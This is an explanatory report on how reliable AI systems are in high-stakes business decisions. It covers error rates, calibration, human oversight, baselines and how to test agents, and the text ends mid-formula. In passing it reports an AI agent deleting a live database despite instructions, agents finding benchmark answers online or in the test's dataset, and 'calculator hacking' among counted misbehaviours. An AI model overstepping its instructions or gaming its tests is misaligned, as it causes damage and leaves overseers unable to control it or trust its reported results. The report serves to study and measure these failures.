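# Reliability of AI systems in high-stakes business decisions, and what human oversight can add

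## What reliability means and what makes a use high-stakes

Organisations increasingly use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, in work where a mistake can harm someone's finances, legal rights or health. An insurer may use it to assess claims, a law firm to draft court filings, a hospital to write up consultations, and a software company to change systems while customers are using them. Whether such a use is acceptable depends on whether the system's error rate can fall far enough for an important decision, and whether a human reviewer can catch any errors that remain.

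What reliability means and what makes a use high-stakes depend heavily on the kind of error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and a fabricated court quotation. These look like hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a language model that are false or unsupported. A reader who looks up the references can find these errors before anyone relies on the report. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Checking the assistant's work afterward would not have prevented the damage.

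### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions. The model outputs an instruction, such as to look up a booking or issue a refund. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce its next instruction.

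An agent's reliability depends heavily on parts other than the model. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed. An organisation therefore needs to know the error rate of the whole system, including the people who use it, and the model's test score is at best one part of that estimate.

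The same input can give different outputs. The most familiar reason is that the program is usually set to draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. Outputs often vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, because a tiny difference in a total is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the rest of the output can then diverge.

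Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

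Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so answers can differ in wording without differing in substance. On a borderline insurance claim, though, the near-tie may be between "pay" and "deny". Repeatability also doesn't make an answer right, because a perfectly repeatable system repeats its mistakes.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical example, with made-up figures, illustrates the terms that follow. A health insurer uses a language model to read each claim and recommend paying or denying it. The insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, and the model's recommendation is wrong on 2% of them, or 2,000 claims. Of these errors, 1,500 are wrongful payments, where the model recommends paying a claim that the policy does not cover, and 500 are wrongful denials, where it recommends denying a claim that the policy covers.

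The error rate is the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong by a stated standard. Here the rate is 2%, and the standard is the wording of the policy. The rate is undefined without a standard, since two experienced claims handlers may read the same clause differently. It also depends on the denominator. Wrongful denials are 0.5% of all claims but a larger share of denials, because the insurer pays many claims, and the second figure matters more to a patient whose claim was denied.

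Severity is how much harm one error does, regardless of how often errors occur. A wrongful payment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial may leave a patient without treatment. If there were 500 wrongful payments and 1,500 wrongful denials instead of the reverse, the error rate would still be 2%, but three times as many patients would be wrongly refused. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that are each right 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and the other sometimes deletes documents permanently, so few organisations would consider them equally acceptable.

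An AI system is consistent if it produces the same outcome each time it runs the same task. An airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two is inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successful runs, *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². The result is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The refund agent scores 0.04. An agent that wrongly denied the refund on all five attempts would score 1, so consistency has to be considered alongside the error rate. Consistency is still useful because, if the errors fall on the same cases every time, an engineer can find the pattern and fix it or keep those cases away from the system.

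Many systems can attach a confidence figure to an answer, and the usefulness of that figure depends on two properties. One is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Poor calibration does damage when an organisation bases a rule on the confidence figure. In another hypothetical case from Rabanser and colleagues, a software team automatically blocks any code change that an agent flags as faulty with more than 85% confidence. The team then finds that flags at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, so the rule has been blocking good code.

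Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the insurer's model gave 98% confidence to every recommendation. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 98% of its recommendations are right, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 2,000 that are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. Discrimination can be good even when calibration is bad. If the ranking is sound, the insurer can send the least confident cases to a person even when the percentages are off.

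Abstention is declining to answer, or passing the case on, instead of guessing. The insurer's model abstains when it sends a claim with an illegible invoice to a claims handler. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when the system lacks adequate support for a conclusion. A system that abstained on every claim would make no errors but also process no claims, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

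Reliability is the wider term. It covers how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does its task, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change, such as when a customer words a request differently or a database returns its columns in another order. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests of 15 models found reliability improving much less than accuracy, argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, because failure is ambiguous, the range of requests is open-ended and the surrounding software keeps changing. The insurer is better placed because it can write down what counts as a wrong decision and knows roughly what claims arrive. But it cannot treat a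 measurement as permanent. Pan and colleagues insist on retesting whatever a change of model, prompt or tool may have affected.

### When 90% is enough

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer loses some time reading and rejecting 10 bad suggestions out of 100 from a coding assistant, but if an unattended agent makes the same 100 changes, the 10 bad ones go live.

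The argument depends on two conditions. The programmer must catch the bad suggestions with less effort than doing the work unaided would take, and the failures must be unpredictable. If all the failures fell on, say, invoices in foreign currencies, the organisation could withhold those invoices and let the system handle the rest alone. A system with a 90% success rate can therefore handle some cases autonomously, provided someone can identify in advance the 10% of cases it would get wrong.

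How high the figure must be before unpredictability stops mattering is a matter of judgement. In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, an essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put it at 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work in high-stakes settings. For the insurer, that would mean between 1 and 100 wrong decisions a year. They present the range as their view, not a result, and acknowledge the opposing view that people might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable. A single threshold for every high-stakes use seems doubtful, since the harm from an error varies so much between uses.

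### What makes a decision high-stakes

Any one of four conditions may make a decision high-stakes: a single error does severe harm, nobody can undo the error, the people affected cannot contest it, or the system makes so many decisions that even a small error rate harms many people.

Legislators and governments use similar criteria. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to weigh several criteria when it considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the intensity of the harm and its ability to affect many people, whether those people can realistically opt out, any imbalance of power between them and the organisation using the system, and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. The Canadian government scores its own automation projects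 with an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in which the impact level depends partly on the duration and reversibility of the decision. An older version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual.

Some errors can be only partly reversed. An insurer can overturn a wrongful denial on appeal and pay the bill, but it cannot undo the delay if the patient put off an operation for weeks. A wrongful payment mostly costs the insurer money, which it may recover or absorb.

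To contest a decision, a person has to know that something went wrong and have somewhere to appeal. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The passenger could contest the refusal because he knew what the chatbot had told him and could go to a tribunal. A patient who is ill and receives a denial without reasons may lack both the information and the strength to appeal.

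A large volume of decisions can make a use high-stakes even when each error does only modest harm. At a 2% error rate, a clinic that processes 50 claims a year can expect one mistake, which its staff might notice and correct. An insurer that processes 100,000 can expect 2,000. If those mistakes share a cause, such as a misreading of one policy clause, they will also repeatedly affect the same kind of patient.

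### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" can mean several arrangements that give people quite different powers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role in the decision. A human in the loop must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system's decisions, which take effect by default, and can step in. A person may also review only logs, samples or totals after the event. This is sometimes called being "over the loop", and the paper treats it as a delayed form of being on the loop. This reviewer can change how the system handles future cases but cannot stop a decision that has already taken effect.

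A practical way to distinguish oversight roles is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The insurer's letters don't go out if a claims handler must sign every decision, but they do if a supervisor only has an hour to veto each one. An analyst who studies monthly totals might notice that denials have doubled, but only after last month's patients have received their letters. Elapsed time doesn't determine the role, because a reviewer can still stop a wrongful denial if the insurer holds a week's letters until someone has reviewed the batch.

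A person can be required to sign off on a decision without really checking it. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, cites European guidelines on this problem. Under those guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated for Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions avoids the issue by also covering systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

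The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. It considers that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, partly because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

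The effect of the insurer's 2% error rate depends on whether a person must approve the system's recommendations. If they take effect automatically and nobody intervenes, all 2,000 errors become decisions. If approval is required, an error becomes a decision only when a reviewer approves it. Over 250 working days, reviewers would check 400 recommendations a day, including an average of six to pay claims wrongly and two to deny them wrongly, without knowing which ones are wrong.

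## Setting the error rate a decision can tolerate

Before testing a system, an organisation should decide what error rate it can accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the test produces. It can do this in four steps: list the kinds of error the system can make, work out what harm each kind does and to whom, measure how often the current process makes the same errors, and set a separate limit for each kind.

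### Counting harm instead of errors

Suppose the invented insurer audits its claims handlers and finds that they get 3% of claims wrong, or 3,000 a year, compared with the model's 2%. The model makes fewer errors overall but more wrongful denials. It wrongly pays 1,500 claims and wrongly denies 500, while the handlers wrongly pay 2,700 and wrongly deny 300. Suppose also that a wrongful payment costs the insurer $400 on average, and that a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm to a patient through bills, delayed treatment and worse health. The expected cost is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the average cost of that kind, added together.

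| Kind of error | Who bears it | Cost of one | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payment | Insurer | $400 | 2,700 errors, $1.08m | 1,500 errors, $0.60m |
| Wrongful denial | Patient | $10,000 | 300 errors, $3.00m | 500 errors, $5.00m |
| Total | | | 3,000 errors, $4.08m | 2,000 errors, $5.60m |

The model makes a third fewer errors than the staff and does 37% more harm.

The $10,000 is the least certain number in the table, since nobody can price a delayed operation exactly. Switching to the model avoids 1,200 wrongful payments and adds 200 wrongful denials, so it reduces harm only if a wrongful denial is less than six times as bad as a wrongful payment. With wrongful payments at $400, the insurer only has to judge whether a typical wrongful denial does more or less than $2,400 of harm.

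A crude severity scale can reverse the result. Rabanser and colleagues score agents' rule violations by multiplying their frequency by their severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A high-severity violation therefore counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If the insurer used these weights and rated wrongful payments low and wrongful denials high, the model would score better than the staff.

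Averages can also hide rare disasters. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat their safety score as a separate constraint and leave it out of the overall reliability score. An average of $10,000 might combine many delayed scans with a few deaths. If so, the insurer should set a stricter limit for urgent treatment than for routine care.

Even with good cost estimates, a limit on the total would let the insurer offset harm to patients against its own savings. If the model still made 1,500 wrongful payments, its total would equal the staff's at 348 wrongful denials. The insurer would save $480,000 on wrongful payments, and 48 more patients than before would lose cover they were entitled to. Separate limits prevent this trade. If the insurer takes its staff's record as the maximum, it can allow 2,700 wrongful payments and 300 wrongful denials, or 0.3% of claims. The model meets the first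 limit and fails the second. (Proving that a system meets such a limit is a separate statistical problem.)

### How often people get it wrong

An organisation has to measure its own staff's error rate to get a usable baseline, but published audits give an idea of the likely range and of how such figures can mislead.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) provides the closest real counterpart to the insurer's wrongful denials. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The auditors drew a random sample of 500 denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019, and excluded 70 as ineligible. Coding experts checked the rest against the coverage rules. Where medical necessity was in question, a physician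 read the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree before the auditors counted a treatment as necessary. The auditors estimated that the request had met the rules in 13% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance and 18% of refusals to pay for treatment already given.

These are shares of denials, not of all requests. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5% of authorisation requests and 9.5% of payment requests in 2018, which would put wrongful denials at very roughly 0.65% and 1.7% of all requests. The figures also include some software errors, because badly programmed claims software caused some of the wrongful payment denials. Counting successful appeals instead of auditing would have understated the error rate for authorisation denials. Insurers overturned about 86,000 of 1.5 million authorisation denials on appeal in 2018. That is under 6%, less than half the share that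 the auditors found to be wrong.

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, US states made an error in 44.5% of the cases in which they denied, terminated or suspended a household's food benefits in fiscal year 2023. That figure includes late or unclear notices and other procedural faults. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, which is the better baseline for a system that recommends decisions.

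Congress has set a limit for a different measure, the error rate in payments to households that do receive food benefits. USDA (2026) put this rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, against a threshold of 6%. States at or above the threshold will have to fund 5% to 15% of their benefits, in most cases from October 2027. To measure the rate, states review about 50,000 case files a year and USDA re-examines roughly half, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. Small errors don't count, with the cut-off set at $57 for 2025, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The rule limits the frequency and size of errors, but it leaves out households that a state wrongly refuses altogether, who may suffer the most.

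A baseline also has to match the mix of cases. *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates that 6.55% of traditional Medicare spending was improper in fiscal year 2025. The rate was 3.15% for inpatient hospital claims and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Reviewers check about 37,500 claims a year, both paid and denied, according to CMS's introduction to CERT. The 6.55% figure includes underpayments and payments with too little documentation to judge, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026), so it overstates the share of decisions that were wrong.

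*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) counted missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis in 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals. Two internists independently read each patient's records, and senior colleagues helped resolve unclear cases. The reviewers found at least one error in 52 patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). Five patients (1.4%) suffered major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event. The internists initially agreed on an error in only 18 patients and disagreed about another 48, of whom 32 were, after discussion, judged to have had an error. They could also read later notes that the treating doctors didn't have at the time. An AI system's score on written test cases is therefore not comparable with this 15%.

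Disagreement is also common in legal document review, where lawyers search large collections for documents relevant to the other side's request. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a case study in which junior lawyers coded about 45,000 documents and an expert independently coded a random sample of 1,000. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted. The expert may also have made mistakes. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, one expert judged the same documents twice, and the two sets marked as relevant overlapped by only 60% to 81%.

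The original case study reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while an older machine-learning process found 64%. But the older process kept only documents that the junior lawyers had also approved, so their rejections capped its score at about 66%. Without that filter, it found 97%, though Cormack and Grossman think most courts or parties would probably consider the review cost disproportionate. They have a stake in the comparison because they promote their own method, but the cap follows from simple arithmetic. A fair comparison would use complete processes with the same human steps in each.

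### Targets in safety engineering

Industries in which a fault can kill people set much stricter limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades protective functions, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, by safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the SIL 4 limit as one failure in 10,000 uses for functions that operate occasionally, and one in 100 million hours for those that run continuously. Rabanser and colleagues give the per-use limit as one in 100,000. Each level covers a range, so the two per-use figures are probably the ends of the range for SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, gives SIL 4 on the railways as between one hazardous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours.

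In civil aviation, the more severe a failure is, the less often it may occur. A minor failure, such as one that causes passengers discomfort or slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur once in 1,000 flight hours, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). For catastrophic failures, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one per billion flight hours. That target seems to apply to individual causes of failure. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives one failure per 10 million hours for the whole aircraft and one per billion for each key component. Engineers divide the allowance among the components, then check that the total stays within the limit using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine.

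If the insurer adopted the SIL 4 limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, it could tolerate at most 10 wrong recommendations a year instead of 2,000. The hourly limit makes little sense for claims because, at 50 claims an hour, one failure in 100 million hours would mean one error in five billion claims, or 50,000 years of the insurer's work.

Deciding what counts as a failure is a more basic problem than choosing a unit. An IEC 61508 target covers dangerous failures of a specified safety function, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out, so engineers know in advance what they are counting. A language model's answer can fail in many ways, some of which, such as an unsuitable tone, depend on what the user wanted. The model's error rate may also change with the wording of a request or the order of the documents supplied.

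Engineers also need evidence to justify such small numbers. For conventional software, they can examine the code without running it or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that neither these methods nor comprehensive testing transfers to machine-learned models. Combining components can reduce errors, but multiplying their failure rates gives too low a figure if they tend to fail together. Two checks that each miss one error in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

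The practice of allowing severe failures less often than mild ones does transfer. The Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which shares several authors with the work by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends IEC 61508 as a model for this. It suggests stricter thresholds for a chatbot that handles financial transactions than for an internal research assistant. The insurer could likewise allow a lower rate of wrongful denials for cancer treatment than for walking frames.

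### What counts as acceptable

One view is that a system is acceptable if it performs at least as well as the average person now doing the job, because rejecting it would keep a process that does at least as much harm. The insurer's example shows that this comparison has to hold for each kind of error. The human baseline can also be too low. Insurers whose systems matched the human record in the Medicare Advantage audit would be automating a practice that the auditors wanted corrected. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents thought a system that screens for disease should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for a system that supports diagnosis.

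The average is sometimes too demanding a standard, because the realistic alternative is a long wait for an overworked specialist. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) ask whether a slightly less accurate system might be worthwhile if it reduced radiologists' workload. They conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people, provided it maintains reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments.

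British safety law uses a different test. An operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. This test can be combined with fixed limits. For workers at large industrial plants, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* cites a maximum tolerable risk of death of one in 1,000 a year and a target of one in a million.

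Suppose a second reading of the model's recommended denials would cost the insurer $400,000 a year and prevent 200 wrongful denials, each of which does $10,000 of harm. At $2,000 per denial prevented, the insurer should pay for the second reading even if the model already matches the staff. If a further check cost $1m and prevented another 20, the insurer would be spending $50,000 per denial prevented and could reasonably decline. When improvements are cheap, this test is stricter than requiring the model to match the average person. However, the insurer has a reason to underestimate the harm, because it pays for the checks while patients bear the errors. A fixed maximum number of wrongful denials, such as the staff's 300, limits the damage if it does so. Any legal duties apply in addition to this calculation.

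Others would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Lenskjold and colleagues polled staff at a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI program for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. The 44 respondents analyzed would accept errors in an average of 11.3% of human readings but only 6.8% of the AI's. In an earlier validation study, the program had an error rate of 13%, while human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The human readers would therefore also have exceeded the limit for AI. The poll was taken informally at a morning meeting and included secretaries and administrative staff as well as clinicians.

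Patients' preferences are mixed. Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, largely because they found human error understandable. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients who ranked hypothetical services cared much more about the error rate and whether there was a second check than about whether a human or AI made the decision. The studies asked different questions, but they give little support for assuming that patients always want a stricter limit for AI.

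Two women in the mammography study gave a better reason for strictness when they pointed out that a machine can repeat the same mistake across many patients. In the Medicare Advantage audit, for example, an insurer's software failed to send certain claims for manual review and made an in-network provider look out-of-network. The insurer discovered the fault only after the auditors asked about one $108 claim, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

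If each error does the same harm, 500 wrongful denials from one fault do as much harm in total as 500 unrelated ones. A single repair may stop them all, but the harm grows until someone notices the fault. People also repeat errors when they follow the same bad rule. The HHS Office of Inspector General traced many wrongful refusals of authorisation to insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan.

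This is a stronger argument for limiting how many errors any one fault can cause than for demanding a lower overall error rate. For example, the insurer could suspend the model's denials under a policy clause once an audit finds five wrongful ones with the same cause. A fault that caused half of the model's 500 wrongful denials would produce about five a week, so the insurer would need to audit often enough to find them quickly.

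## Measuring the error rate before release

An insurer that accepts at most 300 wrongful denials per 100,000 claims must check whether its system stays within that limit. Before release, it can draw a sample of real claims, have experts decide the correct answer for each, run the system on each claim several times, grade the results, and calculate how high the true error rate could be. A mistake at any of these steps can make the system look several times better or worse than it is.

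### Drawing cases from real work

The sample should resemble the claims the system will handle, so the simplest method is to draw at random from recent claims, including the illegible and disputed ones. Public tests rarely work this way. In τ-bench, a test from the company Sierra, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer by consulting a database and following a written policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would get worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than its score suggests.

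Deliberately hard cases help find faults, but they don't show how often those faults occur in normal use. To estimate this, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real conversations after release. Over three releases, the forecast rates correlated strongly with the actual ones (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and were generally within a factor of two to five.

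For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the worst case, it forecast 1.7 instances of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live service, such as in how tools respond. Because the same model graded both sets of replies, the comparison cannot reveal that model's grading mistakes. The study also left out enterprise customers and conversations with attachments, which are closest to an insurer's use.

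The insurer could replay last quarter's claims without acting on the results. Claims are easier to replay than conversations because the documents are the same whichever model reads them. However, any tool that looks up a patient's cover has to return what it would have returned when the claim was first processed.

Public test questions and answers can end up in training data, so a model may also recall an answer instead of working it out. An agent with web access can look it up. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found solutions to cybersecurity exercises in blogs, or opened the test's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The insurer's claims are not public, but its supplier may have trained the model on old ones, so the sample should come from claims that arrived after training ended. If engineers study the errors and adjust the prompt, they need a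 new sample, because they have fitted the system to the old one.

### Settling the right answers

A wrong answer key can make a correct output look like an error or hide a real error. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found faults in the other 24. These faults include incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions, according to Princeton HAL's page about the test, *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

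Kirgis and colleagues separately found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better agents failed relatively often, then had language models reassess the results and checked each task by hand. Across the 13 agents, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% without the faulty tasks, because agents almost never completed a faulty task all five times.

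*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar fault in τ²-bench, a later version. A customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708, but the grading program failed it because the answer didn't contain "1628".

The share of wrong reference answers varies widely between tests. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports 221 wrong reference answers out of 4,308 in older English test sets, or 5.1%. The rate was 0.1% in one set of reasoning problems and 13.4% in Web Questions, where some answers were out of date or some questions had several valid answers. Language models made these checks, so the counts are approximate. Faults in a test can also inflate scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, found that invalid tasks had capped the scores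 of strong models, while a separate scoring flaw had raised those of some models.

Checking the answer key only where a good system's answer was marked wrong saves work, but it biases the result in the system's favour because it misses errors in the key that match the system's own errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrected a test on long documents this way, acknowledges that the overall share of wrong keys is unknown without a random audit.

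Even careful experts make mistakes, and when a model's error rate is low, their mistakes can outnumber the model's. Suppose the insurer's experts write an answer key for 10,000 claims and get 3% wrong, while the model independently gets 2% wrong. The test will show 488 model errors instead of 200. The experts' mistakes account for 294 of these, and the test misses 6 of the model's real errors because the experts made the same ones. The insurer can reduce the problem by having two experts judge each claim without seeing the model's output. A panel should then re-examine every claim on which the model and the key disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.

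### Running each case several times

A single run cannot show whether the model always gets a claim wrong or only sometimes does. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and often report pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance for that task is *p*^*k*.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have a different pass^k. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is 90%, and its chance of succeeding in all five runs of a randomly chosen task is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 66%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The first agent scores higher because its failures are concentrated in half the tasks.

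To estimate pass^k from *n* runs of each task, an evaluator counts the successes, *c*, on each task and calculates the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. This share is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

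Real agents' failures are heavily concentrated. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Occasional failures still affected the time horizon, METR's measure of an agent's ability, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Another analysis Zhao cites found that the horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. Runs launched together may agree partly because they share server conditions, so evaluators should spread them over several days.

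The insurer decides each claim once, so its expected number of errors depends on the average success rate, not on pass^k. Pass^k matters more when an organisation needs the same task done correctly every time, such as a nightly payment run. For the insurer, repeated runs mainly help with diagnosis. A claim that the model always gets wrong suggests a misread clause, while one that it sometimes gets wrong is probably a near-tie. But repeats are a poor substitute for more claims. Running 300 claims five times gives 1,500 results, but if the model almost always repeats its answer, they provide little more information than 300 results would.

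### Grading the results

A simple program can check whether a system answered "pay" or "deny", but judging the reasons in a denial letter requires reading it, and evaluators often use another language model for this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found unstable verdicts in LiveMCPBench, a test in which a model both writes and applies the marking criteria.

The rarer the system's errors are, the more a grader's false alarms distort the measured error rate. Suppose a model grader marks 1% of correct claims as wrong and misses 10% of real errors. On 10,000 claims with 200 errors, it flags 278 as wrong. If engineers cut the errors to 10, it still flags about 109, almost all of them false alarms. The true error rate would fall by a factor of 20, but the measured rate would fall by a factor of only about 2.5. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the grader with human judgements on cases that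 nobody used to develop its instructions. When errors are this rare, people should also recheck every output that the grader marks as wrong.

A correct result can also come from a faulty process. The insurer's model might correctly deny a claim but cite the wrong clause, and the same reasoning could produce a wrongful denial next time. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) consider this problem in drug development, where there may be no agreed right answer. A system that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial may read the trial's requirements and the hospitals' recruitment records correctly, yet produce a misleading ranking because one component failed to pass on the hospitals' current capacity. They recommend checking the information used and the steps taken as well as the final output.

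Reading the records of each run can also expose faults in the grading. Kirgis and colleagues list two such faults, a scoring bug and an overly strict numerical tolerance, which caused tests to underestimate Claude models by 16% and 17%.

### From a clean test to an upper bound

Suppose the insurer tests *n* claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the claims are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

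(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

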